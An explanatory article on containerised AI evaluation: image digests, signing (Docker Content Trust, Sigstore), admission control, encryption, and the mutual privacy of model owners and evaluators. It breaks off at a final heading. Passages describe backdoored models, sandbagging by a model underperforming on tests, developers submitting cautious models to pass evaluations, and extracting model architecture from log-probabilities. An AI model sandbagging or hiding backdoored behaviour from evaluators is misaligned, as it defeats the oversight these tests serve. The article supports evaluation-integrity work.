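# Containers for trustworthy AI evaluation: signed registries, fixed versions and restricted runtimes

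## Containers, images and registries, and who distrusts whom in an evaluation

A software container is a running program that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. It starts from a package that holds all the files the program needs, so it runs on a developer's laptop much as it runs in a data centre. Software companies have used containers for years for that reason, but containers could also help people who test AI models. An outside evaluator often has to test a model whose owner will not reveal its inner workings, using questions that the evaluator does not want the owner to see. If the model came in a closed package, ran under fixed rules and gave out only its answers, each side might accept the result without having to trust the other. How far that works depends on how containers are built and on who controls the machine.

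### One model, from build to test

A company that has trained a language model might want an outside laboratory to measure how much the model helps with cyberattacks. The company's engineers would first build an image. *What is an image?*, an introduction by Docker, whose tools made containers popular, describes an image as a standard package of the files, libraries and settings that a container runs on. Nobody can modify an image once it exists, so an engineer who wants a change has to make a new one.

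An image consists of layers, and each layer adds, deletes or changes files. The example in Docker's *Understanding the image layers* has five layers: basic system commands, the Python programming language, a list of the libraries the application requires, the libraries themselves, and the application's source code. The company in our example could add a sixth for the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. That layer would be far larger than the others. Images typically take up tens of megabytes, according to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*, whereas a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up fourteen gigabytes.

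The manifest is a small file that identifies each layer, and the image's configuration, by its digest. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if a single byte of the file changes. The layers are stored and fetched separately from the manifest, as IANA, the body that registers internet file types, notes in its entry for the format. The manifest has its own digest, which people use to identify the whole image. If someone alters one byte of the weights, the weight layer gets a new digest, the manifest has to list the new value, and the manifest's digest changes too. Anyone who recorded the old manifest digest can recalculate it and see the difference.

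The engineers then upload the image to a registry, a server that stores and distributes images, and attach a tag such as "v1.2". They can later move the tag to a different image. In Docker's tutorial, the user requests a demonstration image without specifying a version, so Docker uses the tag "latest". It downloads eight layers and prints a digest beginning "sha256:eedaff45". The tag may later point to different files, but the digest will always identify these ones, so evaluators who want to fix a version record the digest.

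Two laboratories can get different files from the same tag, even if they pull it on the same day. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) image format allows an index that points to several manifests, each for a different type of processor. Laboratories with different processors may therefore both report that they tested "v1.2" when they ran different images.

The laboratory in our example downloads the image, checks the digest and starts a container. The runtime, the software that starts containers, stacks the layers into what looks like one file system and adds a new writable directory for this container alone. Anything the container writes goes into that directory and the layers stay unchanged, so the laboratory can start ten containers from one image and each will begin with identical files. Results that must outlast the container have to be stored outside it, so an evaluation's transcripts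 and scores leave through a channel that someone else controls.

*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, lists the ability to build, test and approve exactly the same artifact as one of the main benefits of containers for an organisation. An image can go from a development lab to a test lab and on into production without modification. That is close to what an evaluator wants, but the benefit covers only what is in the image. When starting a container, the operator sets which network connections it may open and how much memory it may use.

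### Containers share a kernel, virtual machines do not

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory, opens files and sends data over the network. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which keeps their processes apart. A virtual machine represents an entire server and, according to Red Hat, a supplier of Linux systems, must include a full operating system. This makes virtual machines heavier than containers, but it also gives each one its own kernel.

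The shared kernel is a weak point because a program that exploits a flaw in it may break out of its container. Chandramouli and colleagues discuss this threat, known as escape. Their recommendations include a list of the requests that each container may make to the kernel.

Containers have a more basic limit for evaluations, even when the software has no flaws. The kernel protects the host and other containers from the program inside a container, but it does not protect that program from the host. Whoever administers the machine can read a running container's memory, including the weights in use and the test questions as they arrive, and can change its inputs and outputs. An ordinary virtual machine has the same problem because its kernel also runs on a machine that somebody else administers. Some newer processors can encrypt memory to protect it from the host's administrator, and those need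 to be discussed separately.

### Three parties and their fears

An evaluation has three roles: the model owner, who made the model; the evaluator, who tests it; and the host operator, who controls the machine on which the test runs. One organisation often fills two of them. When an evaluator sends questions to a model over the internet, the owner is also the host operator. The evaluator takes that role when the owner ships an image to the evaluator's laboratory. If a neutral third party runs the machine, a different organisation fills each role.

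Model owners fear theft of the weights most. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copied the files would avoid that cost. Owners also protect the model's architecture, its training data, the details of its safeguards and any version that lacks safeguards.

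Evaluators worry that their test items will leak into training data, because a later model could then score well from memory and the test would no longer be a good measure of its ability. Some items, for instance in cybersecurity, are hazardous in themselves. Evaluators also worry that an owner might submit a cautious version of a model for the test and sell one that complies with more requests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official tests, and weakened the emission controls at other times. They point out that an AI developer would not need to detect tests this way, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

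The host operator has to run software that it did not write and might not be allowed to inspect. It fears that the software will escape into its other systems, and that it will be blamed if something leaks. The person who reads the result, such as a regulator or a customer, fears that somebody made up the score, and none of the other three parties can easily reassure them.

### The mutual privacy problem

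Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the conflict between model owner and evaluator. Let $I_M$ be all the information the owner has and $I_E$ all the information the evaluator has, where "information" includes weights, datasets, facts and assurances that something is true. Each party has a private set that it wants to keep from the other, $P_M \subset I_M$ for the owner and $P_E \subset I_E$ for the evaluator. The evaluator also needs the owner to supply $R_E$, a subset of $I_M$, and the owner needs the evaluator to supply $R_M$, a subset of $I_E$.

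There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something that the owner wants to keep private, or the reverse. It is a *mutual* privacy problem if both are true at once:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The first overlap is easy to see, since evaluators may need the exact version of the model, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, a copy without safeguards, and sometimes the weights or the training data. The second is less obvious. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and handles secrets securely. The simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator at work, which reveals the test questions even though the owner has no real need to read them.

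The second overlap seems partly avoidable. A record that counted queries without storing their text would give the owner some assurance and keep the questions private. For the first overlap, Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, so that an evaluator could tell versions apart without learning anything about how they were made. Much of the case for containers in evaluation depends on finding more substitutes like these.

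ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, shows what happens without them. Its makers keep one set of puzzles fully held out and another they call semi-private. They tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private set, to limit what could leak, because the puzzles had to pass through an interface that OpenAI operated. OpenAI kept its weights private, and the benchmark's makers accepted the risk that those puzzles would leak. Some developers offer not to retain data from such queries, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether that offer covered outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer had kept to it.

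A reasonable argument against so much secrecy is that an owner who knows the evaluator's methods can help improve them. After an early audit of one of its models by the group now called METR, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had they known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the owner already knew. They also propose a neutral intermediary who sees the whole process and tells each party only what it needs to know. A neutral host can fill this role if owners will give up some control and the host is trustworthy.

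### Security gaps as developers see them

Work on secure access has so far focused more on the owner's half of the problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and three workshops that the British defence institute RUSI ran with support from Google. They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models. Developers decide case by case, and agreements use different terms for levels of access.

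Their taxonomy has seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of it from knowledge of how it was made, tampering, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate these risks at three levels of evaluator access, from queries alone to full inspection. The risk of theft is medium with queries, because a patient user can train an imitation on the answers, and high with read access to the model's internals. An image that contains readable weights gives its recipient that deeper access, regardless of the contract terms. Weights shared with selected recipients can leak. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

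The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The larger limitation is that none of the seven categories covers an owner who reads the evaluator's questions or substitutes another model, and the report makes the developer responsible for all its technical controls. One of its procedural remedies for model theft is to log and review evaluators' sessions. These logs could show the owner what the evaluator wants to protect, depending on what they contain and who reads them.

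In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe a possible compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary analyses on the model but cannot copy its weights. A container on a neutral host could offer something like this if the host can be trusted to keep the files in place.

### What a score claims

A published result has the form "model X scored 62% on test Y". To believe it, a reader has to accept four separate claims, which together make up the integrity of the evaluation:

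1. **The named model ran.** The answers came from model X, with no substitute and no human helper behind the interface.
2. **The test data were unseen.** Nobody had fitted the model to the questions. Bucknall and colleagues recall GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a graphics language, which impresses less once one considers that its training data may have held many such drawings.
3. **The stated conditions held.** The model had the tools, network access, safeguards and computing time that the report describes. Time matters because some models do better when they can spend more computation on each answer.
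4. **The score came from that run.** Somebody calculated the 62% from those answers, and did not discard nine worse attempts first.

A digest helps with the first claim but not the second, because a model that has memorised the test still has a valid digest.

A fifth question is whether the tested model is the one that customers later use, since all four claims can be true of a model that the owner never releases. A digest could help answer this, but it identifies an image rather than a model. A harmless library update changes the digest even though the weights stay the same, and an owner who serves customers from its own machines need not show anyone which image is running there.

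Containers offer four controls that bear on these questions. The owner can put the model behind a narrow interface in the image, so the evaluator can query it without reading its source. The host can refuse to start any image that is not on an approved list or lacks a valid signature. The runtime can close network ports and limit what the container does on the machine. A counter at the interface can log each use of the model or the test set and block further use after an agreed number.

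Analyzing the design of these controls can show what they guarantee when every part works and nobody who controls the machine cheats. To learn what happens otherwise, one has to look at how services already run other people's containers, at measurements of registries and repeated runs, and at incidents in which a contained test still gave bad evidence. A few pilots have also tried to remove the need to trust the host operator by having the hardware sign a statement of what it ran.

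## What an image hides about the model inside it

How much an image hides about a model depends mostly on who has the image. The company from the earlier example could keep the image and let the laboratory send questions over a network, or it could send the laboratory the image file. The laboratory can test the same program with the same questions either way, but if it has the file, it can also examine what the file contains.

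### Questions over a network

If the company keeps the image, the laboratory can reach only an endpoint, a network address where a program accepts requests and returns answers. The code and weights stay on the company's server. The container adds little to this secrecy, because a program installed on that server in the ordinary way would be just as hard to inspect from outside. The container is more useful when the parties agree on a neutral host, because the company can hand over one package that the host can start without installing anything else.

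The host can open that package, though. The table shows who can read what under each arrangement, assuming that the container cannot send the questions back to its owner.

| Who runs the machine | Who can read the weights | Who can read the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owner | Owner and evaluator |
| Neutral host | Owner and host | Evaluator and host |
| Evaluator | Owner and evaluator | Evaluator |

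Moving the container to another machine only changes who can read both the weights and the questions.

Grand Challenge, a platform of Radboud university medical center in the Netherlands, hosts medical image analysis contests in which participants submit algorithms as containers. On its forum, zfei201026 (2023), in *The security of docker image*, asked whether the organisers or others could retrieve a submitted container image, or whether the platform would only use it to process the private test data. Grand Challenge's *FAQ* lists a question about who has access to data but none about who can retrieve a submitted container image. The platform has to read the image to start it, so its administrators can presumably read it too. Whether contest organisers can read it depends on the permissions the platform gives them.

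Participants cannot easily leave the model's weights out of the container. According to the instructions for one contest, PANTHER's *Submission of Inference Containers to the Open Development and Testing Phase*, the container has no internet access while it runs, so it cannot fetch the weights from the participant's own server. Other contests have had no platform between participants and organisers. In MuRegPro, a 2023 contest for algorithms that align medical images, participants e-mailed the organisers a file-sharing link to the packaged algorithm. Under CMRxRecon's *Testing Submission* instructions, participants provide a download link to the image file. Once organisers have downloaded the file, they can open it at any time, restrained only by their word or a contract.

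### Deleted files stay in earlier layers

Someone who has an image can see its contents without running it, because each layer is a tar archive that standard tools can unpack.

Deleting a sensitive file in a late step of the build does not remove it from the image, because each layer records only how the files differ from those in the layers below. According to Debian's copy of the OCI's layer specification, *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*, the builder deletes a file called "my-app-config" by putting an empty file called ".wh.my-app-config", known as a whiteout, in the next layer. When the runtime stacks the layers, it leaves out any file that has a whiteout above it, so the program inside the container cannot open it. Anyone who unpacks the earlier layer on its own can still read the file.

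Docker's *Storage drivers* describes a build that copies a folder of files into the image, compiles the application and then removes a cache directory. The cache remains available in the previous layer and still adds to the image's size. If the owner added a step to remove the copied files, an evaluator would still find them in the layer created by the copying step.

Deletion works the same way while a container runs. If the program loads its weights and then deletes the weight file, Docker puts a whiteout in the container's writable layer and the image's copy stays on the host's disk, according to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*. Each layer has its own directory there, which only the machine's administrator can open.

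Build settings can also leak. Docker's *Build secrets* warns that passwords passed to a build as arguments or environment variables remain in the final image. An owner whose build downloads weights from a private server could therefore reveal that server's password to anyone who receives the image. A secret mount avoids this by making the password available only while one build instruction runs. Researchers have surveyed public registries for secrets that builders left behind.

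### Compiling and encrypting

An owner can keep source code out of an image by building the image in stages. One stage holds the source and compiles it into instructions for the processor. The builder then copies only the compiled program into the final image. No layer of the final image has ever contained the source, so the recipient can't recover it from an earlier layer. Microsoft (2025) recommends these multi-stage builds as a way to keep secrets out of an image's build history.

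Compiled code is harder to understand because compiling drops the comments and usually many of the names programmers chose. A skilled reader can still work out what the instructions do, given time. The bigger problem for a language model is that much of what the owner wants to protect is not code. The program cannot answer anything without the weights, so they have to be in the image or reach the container some other way. Anyone who finds them can also infer much of the architecture from the sizes of the matrices.

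Encryption protects weights better, at least while the image is in storage or in transit. containerd's *Configure Image Decryption* describes how this widely used runtime handles images with encrypted layers. A thief who copies such an image from the registry can't read those layers without the key, but the machine that starts the container needs the key. By default, containerd uses a "node" key model, which ties the key to the machine that runs the image, and the sample configuration stores the keys in a folder on that machine.

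An administrator can open that folder and take the key. nerdctl, a command-line tool for containerd, can use the key to make a decrypted copy of the image without starting a container. Encryption therefore keeps out everyone except the people who run the machine. If the evaluator runs it, the owner can't rely on encryption to hide the weights from the evaluator's staff, as the owner wanted.

The developers of containerd intended the node model for hosts that the owner already trusts, and they mention hardware checks that a machine might have to pass before it receives the key. On an ordinary machine, stricter handling of the key would not hide the weights from the administrator, because they are decrypted in memory while the processor uses them. Confidential computing tries to shield that memory from the administrator. Homomorphic encryption instead calculates directly on encrypted data,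 but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

### What the answers disclose

Even if the owner never hands over the image, every answer reveals something about the model, and not only to users who want to train an imitation. Tlaie and Farrell describe tests for inferring from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. An evaluator would use such a test to look for privacy leaks, but a competitor could use it to learn what the owner trained on.

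How much an endpoint reveals about the model depends on what it returns. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, returning only the chosen token reveals at most about 16 bits of information per position. An endpoint that also returned every token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) would send 50,000 numbers per position.

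Those numbers reveal something about how the owner built the model. Just before the last step, a typical model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. This $d$, the hidden dimension, is a design choice that an owner may want to keep secret. A matrix $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the vector into scores, $z = Wh$. The log-probability of token $i$ is its score less an amount that is the same for all tokens:

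$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Since $W$ has only $d$ columns, all score vectors lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, and subtracting the common amount adds at most one more. If $d$ is 4,096, someone who collects the full log-probabilities for 5,000 different prompts will find that at most 4,097 of these lists are independent, apart from rounding errors, and that the others are combinations of them. Counting the independent lists gives the hidden dimension to within one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and others that used log-probabilities to recover details of this sort. An endpoint that returns only the few likeliest tokens reveals less per query, and a limit on queries slows the collection.

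The owner could refuse to return any probabilities, but evaluators would then need many more samples to measure how the model behaves. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the picks has to ask 100 times to estimate this with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, whereas log-probabilities would show the 30% after one query. The difference is larger for rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in a million attempts, an evaluator who takes 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could calculate how likely that reply is, but only if somebody had written it out beforehand.

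### Tests that need the inside of the model

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also gets some internals, such as log-probabilities or certain activations, the numbers that the model calculates on its way to an answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training, on the evaluator's own data belongs here too.
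- **White-box:** the evaluator gets all activations and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output, and can fine-tune the model towards any objective.

Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Tlaie and Farrell, for example, put tests of a model's written reasoning in the grey-box category. A reader who learns only that a test was "black-box" therefore does not know exactly what the evaluator saw. A list of what the endpoint returned would be more informative.

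An evaluator can miss a backdoor when testing a model from outside. A model has a backdoor if somebody has trained it to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. If the phrase consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible phrases, far too many to try. Gradients can help find inputs with a suspiciously strong effect. Tlaie and Farrell include a search for such patterns among the tests that need some access to internals.

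Sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, is also hard to detect from answers alone because it can look like a lack of ability. An evaluator with access to activations can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect internal signs of problems such as dishonesty. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little training brings out the missing skill. Both methods reduce false negatives, where the evaluation misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

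The evidence that white-box methods find more comes from models with published weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had not tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026. The methods would probably find more there too, but nobody outside the companies has shown how much.

When an owner packs a model into an image, they decide which of these tests an evaluator can run through the endpoint. If the endpoint returns only text and the owner later agrees to provide activations, they have to build a new image. An evaluator who administers the machine and can read the weights could run white-box tests without the endpoint.

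### Access levels and trade secrets

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine depth of access with information about the model and time to work. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

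| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a version without safety training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, available tools, topics in and out of the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, responses of the safety filters | Settings used at run time, how the owner ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
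| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the safety filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They match the levels to three standards in the Code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but acknowledge that the text leaves room for disagreement. Actual practice can fall short of even the lowest level. For example, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week to test it. A container with a text endpoint does not provide AL1 by itself, because the owner must also supply other versions of the model and a lot of documentation.

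Owners can object that deeper access puts their trade secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues describe this objection, though they do not quote a company making it. Log-probabilities can expose the architecture, and activations and gradients might let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A competitor could copy how an owner selects its training data. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access also creates security risks, because an attacker could use a list of weaknesses in the safety filters.

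Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could run some grey-box and white-box analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the owner's servers. Other industries give auditors temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms for reading documents. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach", which is plausible because companies have already given outsiders access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning on some models.

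Their case for AL3 is weaker. Leaking a model's weights gives away the product itself, which is not true of an auditor leaking a bank's documents. They also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo external assessments that no law requires. But the companies chose to give only limited access in those assessments, so their participation is weak evidence of what they would accept at AL3.

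Keeping the weights on the owner's servers also returns control of the machine to the owner, who could then substitute another model or watch the evaluator work, even if the evaluator has deeper access.

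## Signatures, fixed versions and lists of images allowed to run

When the company from the earlier example sends its model to a laboratory or a neutral host, the recipient can check that the files are the ones the company approved for the test. A digest identifies the files, a signature identifies who vouches for them, and an admission rule stops the host from starting anything else. These controls can support the claim that the named model ran, provided the machine's operator applies them.

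### From the build to a running container

The signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the image's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If somebody changes the image, verification fails. It is harder to establish who owns the public key and to ensure that the host checks the signature before starting the container.

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a prototype that covers the whole chain. If our company and a neutral host used it, the steps would be:

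1. The company's build server assembles the image and calculates its digest, $d$.
2. The server asks a signing service to sign $d$. The service checks which user is asking, creates a pair of keys for this one signature and gets a certificate that ties the public key to the user's identity for a short time. It signs $d$ and deletes the private key.
3. The service sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
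4. The company stores the image in a registry, with the signature, certificate and proof beside it.
5. The host downloads everything, recalculates the digest and verifies the signature and the proof.
6. The host checks that the signer is on its list of approved people.
7. If all the checks succeed, the runtime starts the container.

Let $\sigma$ be the signature, $C$ the certificate, $pk(C)$ and $id(C)$ the public key and identity in it, and $\mathcal{A}$ the host's list of approved signers. The host admits the image only if it trusts the authority that issued $C$ and four conditions hold:

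$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk(C)}(\sigma, d) = \text{true}$$
$$id(C) \in \mathcal{A}$$
$$(d, \sigma, C) \in \text{log}$$
$$t_{\text{log}} \in [t_{\text{start}}, t_{\text{end}}]$$

The last condition means that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. An image altered on its way to the host fails the first condition, and one that an outsider signed and uploaded to the registry fails the second.

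The log arranges its entries in a tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the host recalculates the root. For a log of 46 million entries, this takes about 26 hashes. Deleting an old entry would change the root, and monitors that had kept earlier roots could notice.

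Fotiou and colleagues assume that such monitors exist, that the certificate authority keeps its key safe and that the signing service deletes each private key. They evaluate security by reasoning through attacks on paper, which supports the logic of the design but is weaker evidence of how well the software would withstand a real attacker.

### What a tag and a digest fix

The registry records which digest each tag points to, and anyone allowed to upload to a tag's repository can usually change where the tag points. If the laboratory requests an image by digest instead of by tag, its software hashes what arrives and rejects anything that doesn't match, so the laboratory doesn't need to trust the registry to send the right image.

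In an evaluation, the person who made the image might be the one who cheats. An owner who could make two images with the same digest could submit a cautious model and sell a different one. The Open Container Initiative relies on collision-resistant hashes, which means no one knows a practical way to find such a pair. With SHA-256, the usual choice, a brute-force search would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

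When images are built for several processor types, an index lists them. The index's digest fixes the set of images but not which one will start, which depends on both the processor and the software. In November 2026, for example, Docker changed its engine to prefer the most advanced image variant that an ARM processor supports. After an update like this, a laboratory could start a different image on the same machine from the same index digest. To avoid this, evaluators can record the digest of the manifest they ran.

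Digests can also differ when nothing important has changed. iximiuz Labs, a training site for engineers, points out that an image may get a new digest when it moves from one registry to another, while its image ID stays the same. The manifest lists the layers in compressed form, and a tool may compress them again during the move, which can change the digest. The ID is a hash of the image's configuration, which identifies the uncompressed layers. An evaluator who finds an unexpected digest should compare the image IDs before alleging tampering.

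In September 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let a forged DNS reply make its engine connect to a registry without checking the server's certificate. An attacker could then substitute an image. A user who requested the image by tag might not have noticed, but if they had requested it by a fixed digest, their software should have rejected the substitute.

However, a digest does not show who made an image, so Docker (2026) refers users to signatures for proof of the publisher's identity.

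### Docker Content Trust

Docker introduced Docker Content Trust (DCT), a system for signing images, in 2015. The publisher signs a list that links each tag to a digest, and users who have turned DCT on follow this list instead of the registry's own records.

Docker Content Trust (DCT) can give two people different images under the same name. In an example from Docker's manual, a publisher signs an image tagged "latest" and later uploads an unsigned one with the same tag. Users with DCT turned on still get the signed image, while everyone else gets the unsigned one.

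Docker Content Trust divides signing among five types of key, which Docker's *Manage keys for content trust* describes. SignPath, which sells signing software, lists what a thief could do with each type, though some of the attacks also require access to the registry or its signing server.

| Key | Purpose | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Starts the chain of trust; the publisher should keep it offline | Sign false images and issue false keys |
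| Targets | Signs tags and lets others sign | Sign false images and appoint false signers |
| Delegation | Lets another person sign tags | Sign false images |
| Snapshot | Signs the current collection of tags | Mix tags from different collections |
| Timestamp | Shows that the collection is up to date | Present an old collection as current |

The timestamp key protects against outdated images, which an ordinary signature does not do because a signature on last year's image is still valid today. However, the system required publishers to look after long-lived keys. A publisher who lost the root key could not recover it, and everyone who had used the signed images had to repair their settings by hand.

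Few people used DCT. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found signatures on 1.0% of the tags on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, in 2023, compared with 97.1% on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures. According to Docker (2025), fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub relied on DCT.

Docker announced in July 2025 that it would retire Docker Content Trust (DCT). The oldest certificates for its own official images began to expire that August, and downloads of those images started to fail for users who had DCT turned on. Docker's workaround was to turn DCT off. In November 2025 Docker removed DCT from its standard command-line tool, although users can still build it as a separate add-on. Docker's timetable includes four trial outages in July and August 2026 and a full shutdown of its signing server on 8 December 2026. After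 that, nobody will be able to sign or verify images through the server, but ordinary downloads will continue. Microsoft is keeping DCT in its Azure registry until 31 March 2028.

An evaluator with an old image signed using Docker Content Trust (DCT) should store the image's digest and ask its publisher for a new signature, which Docker can't supply on the publisher's behalf.

### Sigstore and the Notary Project

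Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes the need to look after a key for years. Developers log in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and receive a short-lived certificate. The prototype by Fotiou and colleagues uses Sigstore's certificate software and its public log, Rekor. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021.

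The Notary Project, which Microsoft recommends as a replacement for DCT, takes a more traditional approach in which a company signs with a certificate from an authority that the recipient has chosen to trust. The project's tool, Notation, stores the signature in the registry. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers, can also store signatures there.

A signature has to be a separate object from the image, because adding it to the image would change the digest that it signs. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) introduced a standard way to link the signature to the image. The signature's manifest has the image's digest in a field called "subject", and the registry can list everything that refers to a given digest. A dishonest registry could leave a signature off the list, so the host should refuse an image if it finds no signature, as well as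 if it finds a bad one.

Sigstore's log helps most when somebody steals a signer's login. If the thief signs a harmful image as an approved user, all four of the conditions above hold and the host admits it. The company can discover the theft only by watching the log for signatures that its staff did not make. If it checks every hour, a false entry can go unnoticed for up to an hour. Fotiou and colleagues suggest that hosts wait for some time after a signature appears in the log before they admit the image. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, but a day's delay matters little to an evaluation that takes weeks, so the trade-off looks much better for evaluators than for ordinary software companies.

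The public log shows who signed something and when, which can be a drawback for model owners. A digest reveals nothing about the weights, but a competitor could learn from the log that a team was preparing a new release. A private log or certificates like the Notary Project's avoid this, but fewer people can then notice a false signature. Hosts without internet access also need one of these alternatives if verifying a signature would otherwise require contacting a public service.

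### Where the host applies the rule

DCT applied its rule in the client, the program people use to give commands to Docker. It was off by default, and users turned it on by setting the variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST to 1 on their own machines. They could then run a tag only if it was signed, although according to Docker's manual they could always get an image by its digest, signed or not.

A client setting protects only users who want protection, because anyone else can turn it off or send their command from another machine. If a laboratory promised a model owner that it would run only signed images, the owner would gain little from this setting beyond the promise itself.

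The container engine, which receives the commands, is a better place for the rule because the rule then covers every user of the machine. Docker's engine can use an authorisation plugin to allow or refuse commands, but the plugin works only if every command passes through it. In March 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that let users bypass such plugins under certain conditions. Since January 2026 its engine has also been able to show verified signature information when a user inspects an image. This helps an evaluator write an accurate report, but it doesn't make the engine refuse unsigned images.

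Larger hosts often use Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes can send every request to start a container through an admission controller, which may reject it. Fotiou and colleagues used a controller called Kyverno, which checks Cosign signatures. Ratify and Gatekeeper together check Notation signatures. Ordinary users can't switch these controllers off.

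The cluster's administrators can still bypass the rule by changing the list of approved signers, exempting a particular group of containers, or logging in to a machine and starting a container without Kubernetes. Moving the rule from the client to the cluster therefore reduces the number of people an outsider has to trust, but the outsider must still trust these administrators. The outsider also cannot see whether the host applied the rule in a particular run, which is one reason for the pilots with hardware proof.

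If a request contains a tag, somebody may move the tag after the admission controller looks up and approves the digest but before the machine downloads the image. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this gap for models. For images, the controller can close it by replacing the tag in the request with the digest it checked.

### Records of how an image came about

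A valid signature on a digest doesn't show what went into the image. In September 2026 Docker fixed a flaw in its build software that let a malicious image plant layers in the store of files that later builds reuse. The contents of those layers did not match their recorded hashes. A company that built its model's image from a store containing such layers could have unknowingly signed the wrong contents.

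The recipient can also check a provenance record, in which the builder signs a statement of the source files, build system and steps that produced a given digest. In-toto is a framework for signed records of each step, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how rigorous the process was. In the prototype by Fotiou and colleagues, the build server submits a SLSA record for signature along with the image's digest. A host could then require images to come from the company's official build system, which would block a private build that an engineer signed on a laptop.

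A company that controls its build system could make it write false inputs into the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutral platform meant to prevent this in model training. Developers submit a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run their own code on the platform's machines. The platform trains the model in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that also identifies the container image. In the paper's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

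A record with the hashes of the training data would stop the owner from later presenting a different dataset as the one it used, but it wouldn't show that the test data were unseen. The hash of a large file reveals nothing about its contents, so someone would have to read both the training data and the test to check whether 200 secret test questions were in the dataset. An owner could also train a model on the test questions elsewhere and submit the result as the starting model, since the record covers only the training on the platform.

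AIBoMGen is a proof of concept that supports classification and regression with one software library. Developers of large language models write their own training code and run it on thousands of processors, so they would have to give up much more freedom to use a platform like this.

Another way to check a build is to repeat it. If independent people build an image from the same source and get the same digest, they no longer need to trust the first builder. This works well for conventional software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, in which over 96% of packages came out identical when testers rebuilt them under varied conditions. Getting identical results from rebuilding a model is much harder.

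### One agreed model and five ways to get another

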